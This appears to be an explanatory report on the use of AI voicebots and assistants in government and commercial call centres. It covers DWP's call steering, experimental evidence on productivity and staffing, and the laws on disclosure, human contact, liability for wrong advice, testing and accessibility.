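An unanswered call can cost a claimant money. In *PIP and DLA claimants underpaid by over £1.6 billion*, the advice site Benefits and Work blames unanswered calls for part of the underpayment of two disability benefits. Most of the underpayment happens because people don't tell DWP that their condition has worsened. Some may have tried to ring, but the auditors don't estimate how many.

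### "What are you calling about today?"

DWP's call-steering system asks callers this question and matches their answers to a fixed list of reasons for calling. DWP's *Conversational Platform*, another official record, explains that the system can then point them to the government's website, help them log in to an online account, tell them when their next payment is due, or put them through to a call handler. It can also check their identity. To build the list, DWP collected 80,000 answers from callers in one week. It began testing the system on Universal Credit calls in November 2023, and by December 2025 about a million calls a month were going through it.

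Callers can ask to speak to a person, unlike those HMRC deflects. But the record justifies sending people online as "the most effective way to reduce costs".

The best evidence for the system is its routing accuracy. Amanda Reynolds, a DWP director general, told the committee that callers reached the right team 97% of the time in tests, compared with around 80% using the old keypad menus. The record lists a 21% improvement in routing, which matches a rise from 80% to 97%, but it also gives 97% as the rate of successful speech recognition, which is a different measure. If the routing figure holds for all million monthly calls, up to 170,000 fewer callers a month go to the wrong team.

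The evidence about sending people online is much weaker. The record reports a "9% increase in deflection" without a starting figure, and doesn't show how many of the callers sent online solved their problem or rang again. The website also may not always be available. *DWP cyber attack prompts warning over scam texts to claimants* (Young, 2026) reports that a cyber-attack was disrupting DWP's online services at the start of December 2026.

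Getting callers to the right team also doesn't mean that the most vulnerable get through first. At the December 2024 hearing, Debbie Abrahams, who chairs the Work and Pensions Committee, asked how quickly DWP would answer someone it already knew to be vulnerable. She raised the case of Philippa Day, a claimant who took her own life after a call to DWP. Schofield wasn't sure DWP could identify such callers in the queue. Reynolds said it couldn't yet, and described plans for call steering. But a system that sorts calls by subject would put a suicidal caller asking about a payment in the same queue as everyone else asking about payments.

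Schofield wrote to MPs soon afterwards that turning calls into text could help DWP identify people at risk of serious harm. He also said DWP would keep improving its phone, postal and face-to-face services for people who need them (PublicTechnology's *DWP targets use of digital in identifying and supporting customer needs* (2025)).

### A larger contract

DWP's first contract for the system, with the software company Omilia, cost £5.1 million for three years from March 2022, according to Contracts Finder (2022), the government's contracts register. DWP is now buying a successor, which it estimated in June 2025 would cost £9 million. It said it wanted to shorten calls by getting people to the right call handler first time (DWP's *Conversational Platform* (2025)). It later raised the estimate, citing new forecasts of its usage (DWP's *Conversational AI Platform* (2025)).

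The tender notice, DWP's *Conversational AI Platform* (2026), values the contract at £19.5 million before tax. The contract was due to start on 6 July 2026 and run for four years, with an option for two more. DWP planned to choose a supplier by 1 June. As of May, the official list of notices showed no award.

If the £19.5 million covers all six years, the system will cost about £3.3 million a year. DWP spent £208 million on its phone services in 2022-23, so saving less than 2% of that each year would cover the cost. Better routing alone might save that much, without discouraging anyone from speaking to a person.

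But call steering doesn't speed up claims, and people chasing progress are the largest source of avoidable calls. DWP estimated that 43% of the time callers spent on its own lines for eight benefits was avoidable. Another 5% went on simple questions that a digital service could answer.

### Savings and staff

DWP's phone service has improved a little. In 2024-25 it answered 43 million calls, up from 37 million, and its answer rate rose from 85% to 86%. The average wait fell by 72 seconds. Andrew Western, a DWP minister, said the department had put extra resources into the service, but he did not say how much call steering had contributed (Hansard, *Departmental Response Times*, 2026).

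Flagging an urgent letter helps only if staff are free to act on it, and MPs remain critical of how DWP treats vulnerable people. In February 2026, Abrahams told Schofield that her committee believed DWP was failing to put their needs first (Markson, *Culture change at DWP too slow, committee chair warns*, 2026). A month earlier, the Public Accounts Committee had warned that delays were pushing people into poverty while they waited for payments (Public Finance, *PAC says poor DWP performance levels risk ‘pushing people into poverty’*, 2026).

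Call steering is part of a wider modernisation programme. In 2023 DWP estimated that the programme would cost £312.1 million over 11 years and bring a net benefit of £680.4 million, with phone services among the largest sources of savings. By March 2024 it had spent £211.5 million, about two-thirds of the total, and it didn't expect that year's planned savings until 2025-26.

DWP's best example of a saving is its child maintenance service, which collects money from separated parents for their children. Reynolds told MPs that after parents could manage their cases online, calls fell from 5 million to 2 million while the number of cases grew by 40%. DWP cut the service's staff by 26% and moved those staff to other work. Staff who used to answer phones now pursue unpaid maintenance, and annual collections have risen from just under £1 billion in 2019 to £1.3 billion.

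These are DWP's own figures, and Reynolds didn't separate the effect of the online service from other changes. But such a large fall in calls, despite more cases to handle, is good evidence that parents no longer needed to ring. They could update their cases online, whereas the call-steering system mostly sends people elsewhere to get their problem solved.

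## Commercial call centres: what AI has done to staffing

None of the tax or benefit agencies has published a test comparing call handlers who used an AI system with others who worked without it, so it is hard to separate the effect of AI from that of other changes. Several companies have run such tests, and national figures are also available for commercial call-centre jobs.

### Help for call handlers

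The best-known study, *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025), examined AI that helped staff rather than replaced them. It tracked 5,172 support workers, most of them in the Philippines, who answered typed questions about business software. An assistant running on an early GPT model read each chat and suggested replies and technical documents. Only the workers could see the suggestions, and they followed 38% of them on average.

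Only two people ran the training sessions and the budget covered a limited number of licences, so the company gave the assistant to 1,636 workers at different times, mostly in the autumn and winter of 2020-21. This let the researchers compare the change in each worker's results with the change among colleagues who didn't have it yet. Managers chose who went first, which could have biased the comparison, but the gain was larger when the researchers used the date each team got the assistant rather than the date each worker did.

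Workers with the assistant resolved 15% more problems an hour, or 0.3 more than the earlier average of about two. The least skilled fifth improved by 36%. The most skilled fifth resolved no more than before, and the quality of their work fell slightly. Newcomers with the assistant did as well after two months as workers without it did after more than six.

A phone line would probably gain less, because part of the gain came from workers handling more chats at once, which nobody can do on the phone. The chats themselves became only 8.5% shorter. On the invented phone line with 50 staff-hours of work an hour, calls 8.5% shorter would save about four staff-hours an hour.

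Brynjolfsson and colleagues say their data can't show what happened to employment. The company might hire more novices, because they become useful sooner, or it might later buy a system that replaces them.

Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, has since tested a similar assistant by giving it to randomly chosen workers. Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Generative AI in Action* that service became faster and customers gave higher ratings, but just as many customers came back with the same problem. The best workers again did worse with the assistant, apparently because it interrupted their work.

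Assistants also seem to help less with failure demand, the calls people make because a service has already let them down. Public phone lines get a lot of these calls. *The Fast-Talking AI Chat Agent*, from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, summarises a year-long experiment by Shunyuan Zhang and Das Narayandas with 138 workers and over 250,000 conversations. The AI speeded up replies and improved customers' mood in some chats, but it performed poorly when the company had already failed the customer.

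### When AI answers customers itself

In August 2024 Alibaba let an AI system talk to customers directly. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment on its shopping site Taobao with 647 workers and 680,676 chats. The AI handled only chats with standard questions, which made up 5.8% of the total. It did this for a randomly chosen 302 of the workers, who supervised it and took over when necessary. The other 345 handled every chat themselves.

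The table compares chats that the AI started with similar ones that a person handled throughout.

| What happened | Share of AI's chats | Chat length | Repeat contact within 7 days | Rating out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI finished alone | 35% | −48% | No clear change | −0.86 |
| Software found the problem too hard for the AI | 44% | +21% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Software detected a frustrated customer | 9% | +50% | +6 points | −0.93 |
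| Worker stepped in first | 12% | +10% | −3 points (weak evidence) | −0.52 |

(The paper gives the first change in length as −64.6%, because it reads logarithmic coefficients directly as percentages. The table converts them.)

The AI finished 35% of its chats, but the average length of all chats on standard questions fell by only about 15%, largely because the chats it handed over took longer than if a person had started them. The average across all chats, standard or not, fell by 3%. Chat length isn't the same as staff time, since the worker supervising a chat can do other work while the AI is typing. Workers used some of that time to concentrate on their other customers, who gave slightly higher ratings.

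Late handovers had the worst results. By the time the software detected frustration, the customer was often already annoyed, and the workers who took over sent fewer messages and did less to find a solution. An agency that makes callers argue with a voicebot before they can reach a person risks the same outcome.

Taobao's system finished 2% of all chats on its own. AI has improved a lot since August 2024, and a company could now automate far more. But a failed attempt still uses up the customer's time and patience, so the share of chats that an AI finishes tends to overstate the work it saves.

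There is less experimental evidence on voicebots. *Voice‐based AI in call center customer service* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2023) studied a telecom company that replaced its keypad menu with an early voicebot. More callers asked for a person at first, but that effect faded. Complaints fell and stayed lower. When the voicebot misheard callers, they complained more and were more likely to ask for a person.

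### Call-centre jobs since 2023

These experiments measured how people worked, not how many people the companies employed. The broadest employment figures come from *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026 by the workforce data firm Revelio Labs. Worldwide call-centre employment was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. Employment was lower than a year earlier in only eight of Revelio's 70 quarterly readings since 2009, all of them in the past two years.

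The fall began in rich countries and coincided with the spread of AI chatbots, but that doesn't prove chatbots caused it. The link is more convincing when call-centre jobs are compared with other office jobs. In middle-income countries, the two grew in step until ChatGPT appeared, then call-centre jobs stalled or declined while other office jobs kept growing. A general slump in office hiring can't explain that difference, though better websites and apps might.

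Revelio builds its headcounts largely from online professional profiles, so it has to estimate how many call-centre workers have no profile or an out-of-date one. Official American figures show a smaller fall. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 2,859,000 customer service representatives in 2023 and 2,753,000 in the latest figures that the trade magazine Contact Center Pipeline (2026) cites, a drop of 3.7%. Many of these representatives don't work in call centres. The bureau expects customer service jobs to keep declining until 2034, according to Contact Center Pipeline (2025).

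American call centres lose 30% to 45% of their staff every year, so employers have more than 750,000 vacancies to fill. The 106,000 jobs lost since 2023 equal about seven weeks of that hiring. A company can therefore shrink by not replacing people who leave, which is another reason "no layoffs" is a weak test of whether AI is replacing staff.

Gartner's *Survey Finds Only 20% of Customer Service Leaders Report AI-Driven Headcount Reduction* (2025) reports that most companies weren't cutting staff because of AI. Of the 321 managers Gartner surveyed that October, 55% said they had kept staffing stable while serving more customers. The figures are self-reported and more than a year old.

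Some of the jobs that rich countries lost may have moved abroad, although that can't explain a fall in the worldwide total. The economist Emma Harrington told Fortune (2026) that companies can trade labour across borders more easily when AI reduces language barriers. The Philippine outsourcing industry employed about 1.9 million people in 2025 and is still growing, according to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026). That number includes other outsourced work, so it doesn't contradict Revelio's figures.

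### A reversal in Australia

Commonwealth Bank of Australia (CBA), the country's biggest bank, cut posts before it knew how much work its voicebot would save. In July 2025 it told the Finance Sector Union that it would cut 90 roles, 45 of them because of a new voicebot on its enquiries line, according to American Banker's *Australia's CBA halts AI-driven layoffs amid union pressure*. ITPro reported that the bank used the voicebot to triage incoming calls and said this had reduced call volumes by 2,000 a week.

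Even if that number was right, it was too small to justify the cuts. Forty-five people working 35 hours a week provide 1,575 hours, or 47 minutes for each of the 2,000 calls. At ten minutes a call, a generous estimate for the simple requests the bank wanted to automate, the voicebot saved about 333 hours a week, the work of roughly ten people.

Members of the Finance Sector Union said calls to the Commonwealth Bank of Australia (CBA) were actually rising. The bank was offering overtime and had team leaders answering phones, according to the union's *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong*. The union says CBA refused to be open about call volumes, so it took the bank to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal.

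CBA gave in on 21 August. It told Information Age that its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations" and that the roles were not redundant. It apologised to the 45 employees and let them keep their jobs, move to another job in the bank or leave with a payment. According to the union, managers admitted they hadn't properly considered that the rise in calls would continue for months.

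Both sides may have been right about the calls. The voicebot could have taken 2,000 calls a week while demand rose by more than that for other reasons. The case shows that CBA's forecast was wrong, but without the weekly totals it doesn't show that the voicebot failed. The posts were also less than 2% of CBA's 2,400 contact-centre jobs.

In July 2026 the bank was still expanding its use of AI, extending a system that directs customers to the right support, according to iTnews' *CBA to take AI orchestration agent beyond its retail bank*. In November, members of parliament were due to question the heads of Australia's four largest banks about thousands of job cuts linked to AI and offshoring, according to The Queenslander's *Bank bosses face inquiry over AI and offshore job cuts* (2026).

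### Cuts that lasted

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, made much deeper cuts. It replaced a 700-person customer service department with AI and saved money, but customer satisfaction fell, according to Value the Markets' *AI shakes up the call center industry*. Klarna then rehired only a handful of people. Information Age lists it among the companies that brought staff back after replacing them with AI, which is true but misleading about how many returned.

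So a company can do without most of its call handlers, at least if it accepts some loss of customer satisfaction. Klarna's experience doesn't show that its customers got equally good help, and without a comparison group, it's unclear how much of the change was due to AI.

### How public callers differ

A poor substitute for staff can last much longer in a public service than in a company, which may lose sales if it answers calls badly. An unhappy Klarna customer can pay some other way, but nobody can choose a different tax agency. The agency still collects most of the tax, and it saves money on the calls it doesn't answer. The long waits after HMRC's phone cuts cost callers more than HMRC saved on calls, but HMRC didn't have to pay that cost.

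Mistakes also take longer to come to light in public services. Someone with a missing parcel will complain within days, while someone who gets wrong advice about a tax deadline may not find out until a penalty arrives a year later. Alibaba's measure of repeat contact and HMRC's test of its online services both cover seven days, so they would miss that mistake. The risk of a lost benefit or a penalty should make an agency slower to replace staff, because it has to check more answers. But a bad system can look good until its mistakes come to light.

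Many people who call public services, including most who ring the Canadian tax agency, need someone to look at or change a record. Banks have the same difficulty, but a company with simple products can automate answers to many questions without opening a customer's file. *VAmoS Part Deux* tested voice systems on simulated calls. On 44% of the scored calls, the systems kept to the limits on account access but didn't make the required change. Some repeated a figure of zero arrears from one tool without checking a second tool for a payment arrangement. If a tax agency's voicebot made that mistake, a caller could miss an instalment.

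Law and policy determine how many people call a public agency, and the agency can't drop a troublesome product or stop taking customers. When Congress changed some people's benefits, Social Security had to handle the surge in calls. CBA misjudged an ordinary rise in demand so badly that it reversed its staff cuts within weeks. An agency that cuts permanent staff after a quiet year takes a bigger risk, since it may have to hire and train replacements after a surge has begun.

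The evidence on AI assistants applies to public agencies better than the evidence on replacing staff. Novices gained most in the commercial studies, and agencies often put inexperienced people on the phones. Social Security, for example, used claims staff who reported getting three hours of training. But the software company had the advantage of training its assistant on chats labelled by outcome, including whether the worker had solved the problem. The Canadian tax agency's own reviewers passed many answers that auditors found incomplete, so an assistant trained on those calls could learn to leave out the same information.

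Underfunded agencies also have more uses for the time an assistant saves. If the Canadian agency's calls had been 8.5% shorter in 2024-25, the same staff could have answered about a million more. Callers abandoned far more calls than that, and the agency deflected millions of others. It could therefore have spent all the saved time answering people who weren't getting through, leaving no posts to cut.

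## What the law requires when a machine answers

Callers can't switch to another tax or benefits agency, so they depend on the law more than a company's customers do. But lawmakers wrote many of the rules on government AI to cover formal decisions, such as refusing a benefit. A voicebot that gives a caller the wrong deadline hasn't made a formal decision, and software that leaves her at the back of a queue often hasn't either.

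### Must I be told it is a machine?

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required providers to make sure people know when they are talking to an AI system, unless it is obvious. The duty covers conversation, so it applies even if a voicebot makes no decisions. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* counts a public authority as a provider if it develops a voicebot, or has one developed, and runs it under its own name.

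Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), callers should hear an explicit statement at the start of the call, such as "This is an AI-powered assistant". The word "assistant" alone isn't enough, nor is a distinctive tone. The system must also disclose that it is AI if the caller asks. Reminders during the call will probably be necessary when callers are elderly or disabled, or when the system handles complaints or gives legal or financial advice. Public phone lines can rarely rely on the exception for obvious AI, because they serve vulnerable people who may not recognise that they are talking to a machine.

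Article 50 doesn't cover keypad menus that follow fixed rules or software that suggests answers to a call handler. Software that reorders the queue doesn't converse with anyone, so this rule gives callers no right to know about it.

The guidelines aren't binding. The Commission approved their content in July and will formally adopt them once translations are ready, according to the European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026). But Article 50 already applies, and violations can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. The Act lets each member state decide to what extent it fines its own public authorities.

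None of the tax and benefits agencies in the earlier cases is in the EU. The US has no general federal rule of this kind, but California has one for its state agencies. Senate Bill 896, which became law in 2024, applies when an agency uses generative AI to communicate with people about services or benefits. On a call, the agency must say at the start and the end that it is using AI, and explain how to reach a human employee. The law probably doesn't cover a voicebot that only plays approved recordings, because it doesn't generate content.

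UK law imposes no general duty to tell callers that they are speaking to a voicebot. Data protection law requires organisations to explain how they use personal data, but they can do this in a privacy notice on a website rather than during the call. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires notice before an automated decision, so it doesn't cover someone who calls with a general question.

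### Can I insist on a person?

Public agencies usually have no legal duty to let callers speak to a person. The IRS is a partial exception. The IRS Restructuring and Reform Act of 1998 requires it to give callers the option of talking to an employee during business hours "in appropriate circumstances". That wording leaves the agency a lot of discretion, and callers who choose the option may still wait in a queue without reaching anyone.

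Companies face stricter rules in some places. Spain's new customer service law, *Ley 10/2025, de 26 de diciembre* (BOE, Spain's official gazette, 2025), allows companies to use AI but aims to ensure that customers can reach a trained person if they want one. It applies to large companies and providers of certain basic services, which have until 28 December 2026 to adapt, according to KPMG (2026). It covers public bodies only when they act as businesses, so it could apply to a publicly run water supplier but not a tax office. Since June 2026, EU law has also given consumers a right to human help before they buy financial services from a company that uses a chatbot or similar online tool.

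Catalonia has gone further for public bodies. The BOE's *Ley 9/2025, de 13 de noviembre* (2025) lets people choose among the channels a Catalan agency has available, which may include phone calls and office visits. That right would make it harder for an agency to push callers online while its phone line is open. The agency also can't require appointments for visits. But the right to choose covers only available channels, and the law doesn't specify that a human must answer the phone. Any provisions that cost the Catalan government money also have to wait for its next budget.

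In the US, a right to reach a human is still only a proposal. U.S. Congress' *Keep Call Centers in America Act of 2025* (2025) is a bill that would make companies ineligible for federal grants if they moved call-centre work overseas. Its sponsors want callers to be able to reach a human in the US and to be told at the start when they are talking to AI, according to Senator Ruben Gallego's *Gallego, Justice Introduce Bipartisan Bill*. The latest action listed in wtfvote.us' *Keep Call Centers in America Act of 2025* (2025) is the Senate's referral of the bill to a committee in July 2025. The bill is aimed at companies, so it wouldn't give people who call Social Security a right to reach a human.

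EU and UK data protection law gives people a right to human intervention, but only when a computer alone makes a decision with legal or similarly significant effects. A voicebot reading out office hours doesn't make such a decision, but triage is less clear. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. By the same reasoning, a priority score could count if staff followed it almost automatically and the resulting delay seriously harmed someone.

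*The Proposed US Bill to Mandate Human Customer Support* (Mitchell, 2025) reports industry analysts' warnings that the bill could create more problems than it solves. The invented phone line described earlier shows one way a right to speak to a person could backfire. After the voicebot took over the easy calls and three posts were cut, 48 call handlers faced 46.7 staff-hours of work an hour. If half of the voicebot's callers insisted on a person, the workload would rise to 48.3 staff-hours, more than the 48 handlers could do, and the queue would grow until people gave up. The original 51 call handlers could absorb the extra work. A legal right to a person therefore needs money for staff.

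### What if the answer was wrong?

A company may have to pay when its chatbot gives a customer wrong information. In 2022 Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's website chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot wrongly answered that customers could apply for the reduction up to 90 days after the airline issued the ticket. Moffatt bought full-price tickets, and Air Canada then refused him a partial refund, pointing to another page on its website that gave the correct rule.

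In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation over an answer its chatbot gave a customer. Air Canada had suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this because the chatbot was part of the airline's website and the customer had no reason to trust one page more than another. It awarded about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees. The ruling doesn't bind other courts, but its reasoning doesn't depend on how the chatbot produced the answer.

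A taxpayer who got an equally wrong answer from the IRS would generally still owe the tax. American courts rarely let informal advice from a government employee override a statute, since any employee could then change the law by mistake. In *Schweiker v. Hansen* (1981), a Social Security employee wrongly told a woman she wasn't eligible for a benefit, so she didn't apply. The Supreme Court refused to make the agency pay what she had missed. In *Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond* (1990), a retired Navy welder lost six months of disability payments after following outdated advice about how much he could earn. The Court ruled that wrong advice can't entitle someone to public money that Congress hasn't authorised. It also worried that agencies would give people less information if they had to pay for every mistake.

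*Automated Legal Guidance* (2020), by the law professors Joshua Blank and Leigh Osofsky, examines this problem in chatbots and similar tools. One of these is the IRS's Interactive Tax Assistant, which asks users questions and tells them how tax rules apply to their situation. They argue that such tools present complicated or unsettled law as if it were simple. The answer can look like a personal ruling, although the agency isn't bound by it. This is also unfair to people without advisers, because a taxpayer who relied on a professional's opinion may escape a penalty more easily than one who relied on the government's own tool.

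Blank and Osofsky's research led to a 2022 recommendation from the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure. It asked agencies to tell users about the limits of automated guidance and let them keep a record of the guidance they received. It also asked agencies to consider whether relying on the guidance in good faith should protect people from penalties, and to announce what they decide. The recommendation isn't binding, but it offers a sensible compromise in which a taxpayer who relied on incorrect guidance in good faith would still owe the correct tax but no penalty.

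US law offers taxpayers limited protection from wrong advice. The IRS must cancel a penalty caused by its wrong advice if it gave that advice in writing in response to a specific written request. A phone call to a voicebot can't meet that test. A typed chat might come closer, although a canned reply may not count as advice on the taxpayer's specific question. The IRS can also forgive some penalties when a taxpayer had reasonable cause for the mistake.

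Since *Schweiker v. Hansen*, Congress has allowed Social Security to backdate an application for retirement, survivor or disability benefits if someone failed to apply because "any officer or employee" of the agency misinformed her. A voicebot is neither, so someone it misled can't be sure of this protection, even though a transcript of her call would be much better evidence than her memory. Congress or the agency could settle this by treating automated advice like advice from an employee.

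Canadian taxpayers are also worse off than Air Canada's customers. The CRA can cancel penalties and interest that result from its incorrect information, but taxpayers generally still owe the tax. In the UK, courts can sometimes hold HMRC to its advice if the advice was clear and unqualified and the taxpayer had disclosed all the relevant facts. A voicebot with a fixed list of questions may not collect those facts, which would make its advice hard to rely on in court.

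Catalonia's new law contradicts itself on whether people must repay a subsistence benefit that was overpaid solely because of an official error. Under one paragraph, they don't have to repay the principal or interest, but under the next, the agency must start recovering the principal without interest. Until courts or lawmakers resolve this, the only clear protections are against interest and other surcharges, and the right to a repayment plan the person can afford. The law's wording doesn't distinguish between human and machine errors.

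### Was the system tested before use?

The main rules on testing and transparency treat answering and routing differently.

| Rule | Voicebot answering general questions | Software that routes or ranks cases |
|---|---|---|
| US federal rules for high-impact AI | Usually escapes | Covered if its output is a principal basis for a decision or action with significant effects |
| Canada's directive | Usually escapes | Covered if it triages applications by criteria the software has set |
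| UK transparency records | Covered | Covered if it significantly influences decisions |
| EU high-risk rules, from December 2027 | Usually escapes | Covered if it classifies emergency calls or assesses eligibility for benefits |

*Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, by White House budget director Russell Vought (2025), sets the current American rules. It requires federal agencies to test high-impact AI before using it, have someone outside the development team review its likely effects, and monitor it afterwards. People affected by its decisions should get a timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate. Agencies had a year, until April 2026, to document that they were following the rules or stop using the system.

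AI is high-impact if its output is a "principal basis" for a decision or action that significantly affects, for example, someone's safety or access to critical government services. A voicebot that reads out approved answers probably doesn't qualify. One that sets up tax payment plans has a weaker case for exemption because it takes action on someone's account. A voicebot that repeatedly cuts off a disabled claimant could also affect her access to a critical service, but the agency itself judges whether its AI is high-impact. Vought recognises that risks can arise when AI "silently declines to take an action", as it does when it never puts a caller through.

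The requirements don't cover software that follows only human-written rules, such as a traditional phone menu. They exempt small, temporary pilots and allow waivers, although agencies must publish summaries of them. Members of the public can't enforce the requirements, which don't apply to the local governments that run 911 centres.

Canada's directive requires federal departments to publish an impact assessment before they put an automated decision system into use. It covers simple rule-based software as well as AI, and it applies to pilots that affect real clients. But the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* excludes chatbots that direct people to government websites and software that forwards emails based on keywords. The directive doesn't bind the CRA, because the law that created the agency exempts it. The chatbot Charlie therefore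 didn't have to meet the directive's standards before launch. Even if the directive had applied to the CRA, the agency would probably have had a good argument for excluding Charlie.

The UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard is broader but requires less. Central government departments must publish a record of any algorithmic tool that significantly influences decisions about the public or interacts with people directly, so a voicebot is covered even if it makes no decisions. The standard is government policy rather than an act of Parliament, and it sets no minimum accuracy. DWP could therefore publish a record of its letter scanner without revealing how many vulnerable people it misses.

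EU law is strictest about emergency calls. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) treat software as high-risk if it judges the urgency of emergency calls, even when it only alerts a human call handler. This would include software that listens for signs of cardiac arrest, like the system in the Copenhagen trial, but not software that only transcribes the call and picks out keywords.

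The draft has no example of a voicebot on a non-emergency line. A call about a towed car isn't an emergency call, but a voicebot that checks whether each caller needs an ambulance is separating emergencies from other calls. An agency that assumed the high-risk rules didn't apply because the line is called "non-emergency" would be taking a legal risk as well as a safety risk.

Under the European Commission's draft, benefits software is high-risk if it assesses eligibility and then ranks applications, because ranking affects when people get help. Software that only suggests which official should handle an application is not high-risk. By that reasoning, a system like DWP's call steering wouldn't be high-risk if it only chose the right team. Most tax helplines wouldn't be either, because tax relief doesn't count as a benefit under the draft.

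The EU has postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as emergency calls and benefits, according to the National Law Review. Systems already in use before then have longer to comply unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030, according to datalawgy in *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*.

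There is a serious case against strict duties before launch. Testing and paperwork take up specialists' time, and the IRS has lost many of its specialists. People also wait while an agency prepares, and that delay could lead to deaths when a 911 centre's non-emergency line is overloaded. Vought argues more broadly that agencies should remove "bureaucratic bottlenecks" so that the public benefits from AI sooner.

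This is a good argument for small trials with staff close at hand, but a much weaker one for launching an untested system nationwide. The American rules already let agencies run small pilots without meeting every requirement, and waive a requirement that would increase overall risk. Basic tests also take little work. British auditors found major gaps in HMRC's chatbot with 53 questions. An agency that can't spare anyone to ask a few hundred questions before launch probably can't spare anyone to fix the answers afterwards. Telling callers they are talking to a machine takes one sentence, so it hardly delays help.

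### What if I cannot use it?

Disability law covers access to public services, so it applies to an agency's voicebot even if the voicebot makes no decisions. One US regulation explicitly requires state and local governments that use automated phone systems to provide effective real-time communication for people who use text telephones or relay services, in which an operator passes messages between the caller and the agency. This includes the non-emergency lines at 911 centres. The Rehabilitation Act gives federal agencies a similar general duty not to exclude disabled people.

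In the UK, the Equality Act requires public services to make reasonable adjustments for disabled people and to plan those adjustments in advance. An agency whose voicebot can't process the speech of people who stammer may therefore have to offer them a simple way to bypass it. Canadian human rights law also requires federal agencies to accommodate disabled people unless this would cause undue hardship. The CRA must meet that duty even though it is exempt from the AI directive. In the EU, the notice telling callers that they are talking to AI must be accessible.

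These duties are important because speech recognition errors don't affect everyone equally. In *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (2020), Koenecke and colleagues tested five commercial systems and found that they got 35% of words wrong for Black Americans and 19% for white Americans. Speech recognition has improved a lot since then, so these rates shouldn't be applied to a voicebot bought today, but they show how an acceptable average can hide a large gap between groups.

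*Careless Whisper* (Koenecke et al., 2024) tested OpenAI's Whisper on recordings of people with and without aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. Whisper invented words or phrases in 1.7% of the recordings of people with aphasia and 1.2% of the others. Long pauses seemed to make this more likely. An invented phrase can be worse than a garbled one, because the system may act on it without asking the caller to repeat herself.

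Researchers can reduce errors by training systems on more varied speech. In a 2025 competition that used recordings from more than 500 people with speech disabilities, the best system got 8.1% of words wrong. If errors fell at random, that system would get at least one word wrong in 64% of 12-word sentences. The true share would probably be lower because real errors cluster. A voicebot can often identify a caller's request despite a wrong word, but one wrong digit in a reference number can make an identity check fail.

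Protection for people who speak other languages varies more. Canadians have a right to deal with the headquarters of federal institutions in English or French. In the US, a 2025 executive order made English the official language and revoked an earlier order that had required federal agencies to plan for people with limited English. Civil rights law still bars organisations that receive federal money from discriminating by national origin, which can require them to provide language help. Vought's rules presume that AI translation is high-impact when the translated reply is legally binding or directly informs an agency's decision, so the presumption doesn't cover translating a general answer about office hours.

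British public bodies must also consider how their policies affect people of different races, ages and disabilities. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had broken this duty by failing to check properly whether its facial recognition software was biased by race or sex. The court held that the force still had to check even though the supplier kept its training data secret. The same reasoning should apply to an agency that buys a voicebot. Before launch, the agency could ask people with different accents and speech disabilities to make test calls, then compare how often each group got what they needed.
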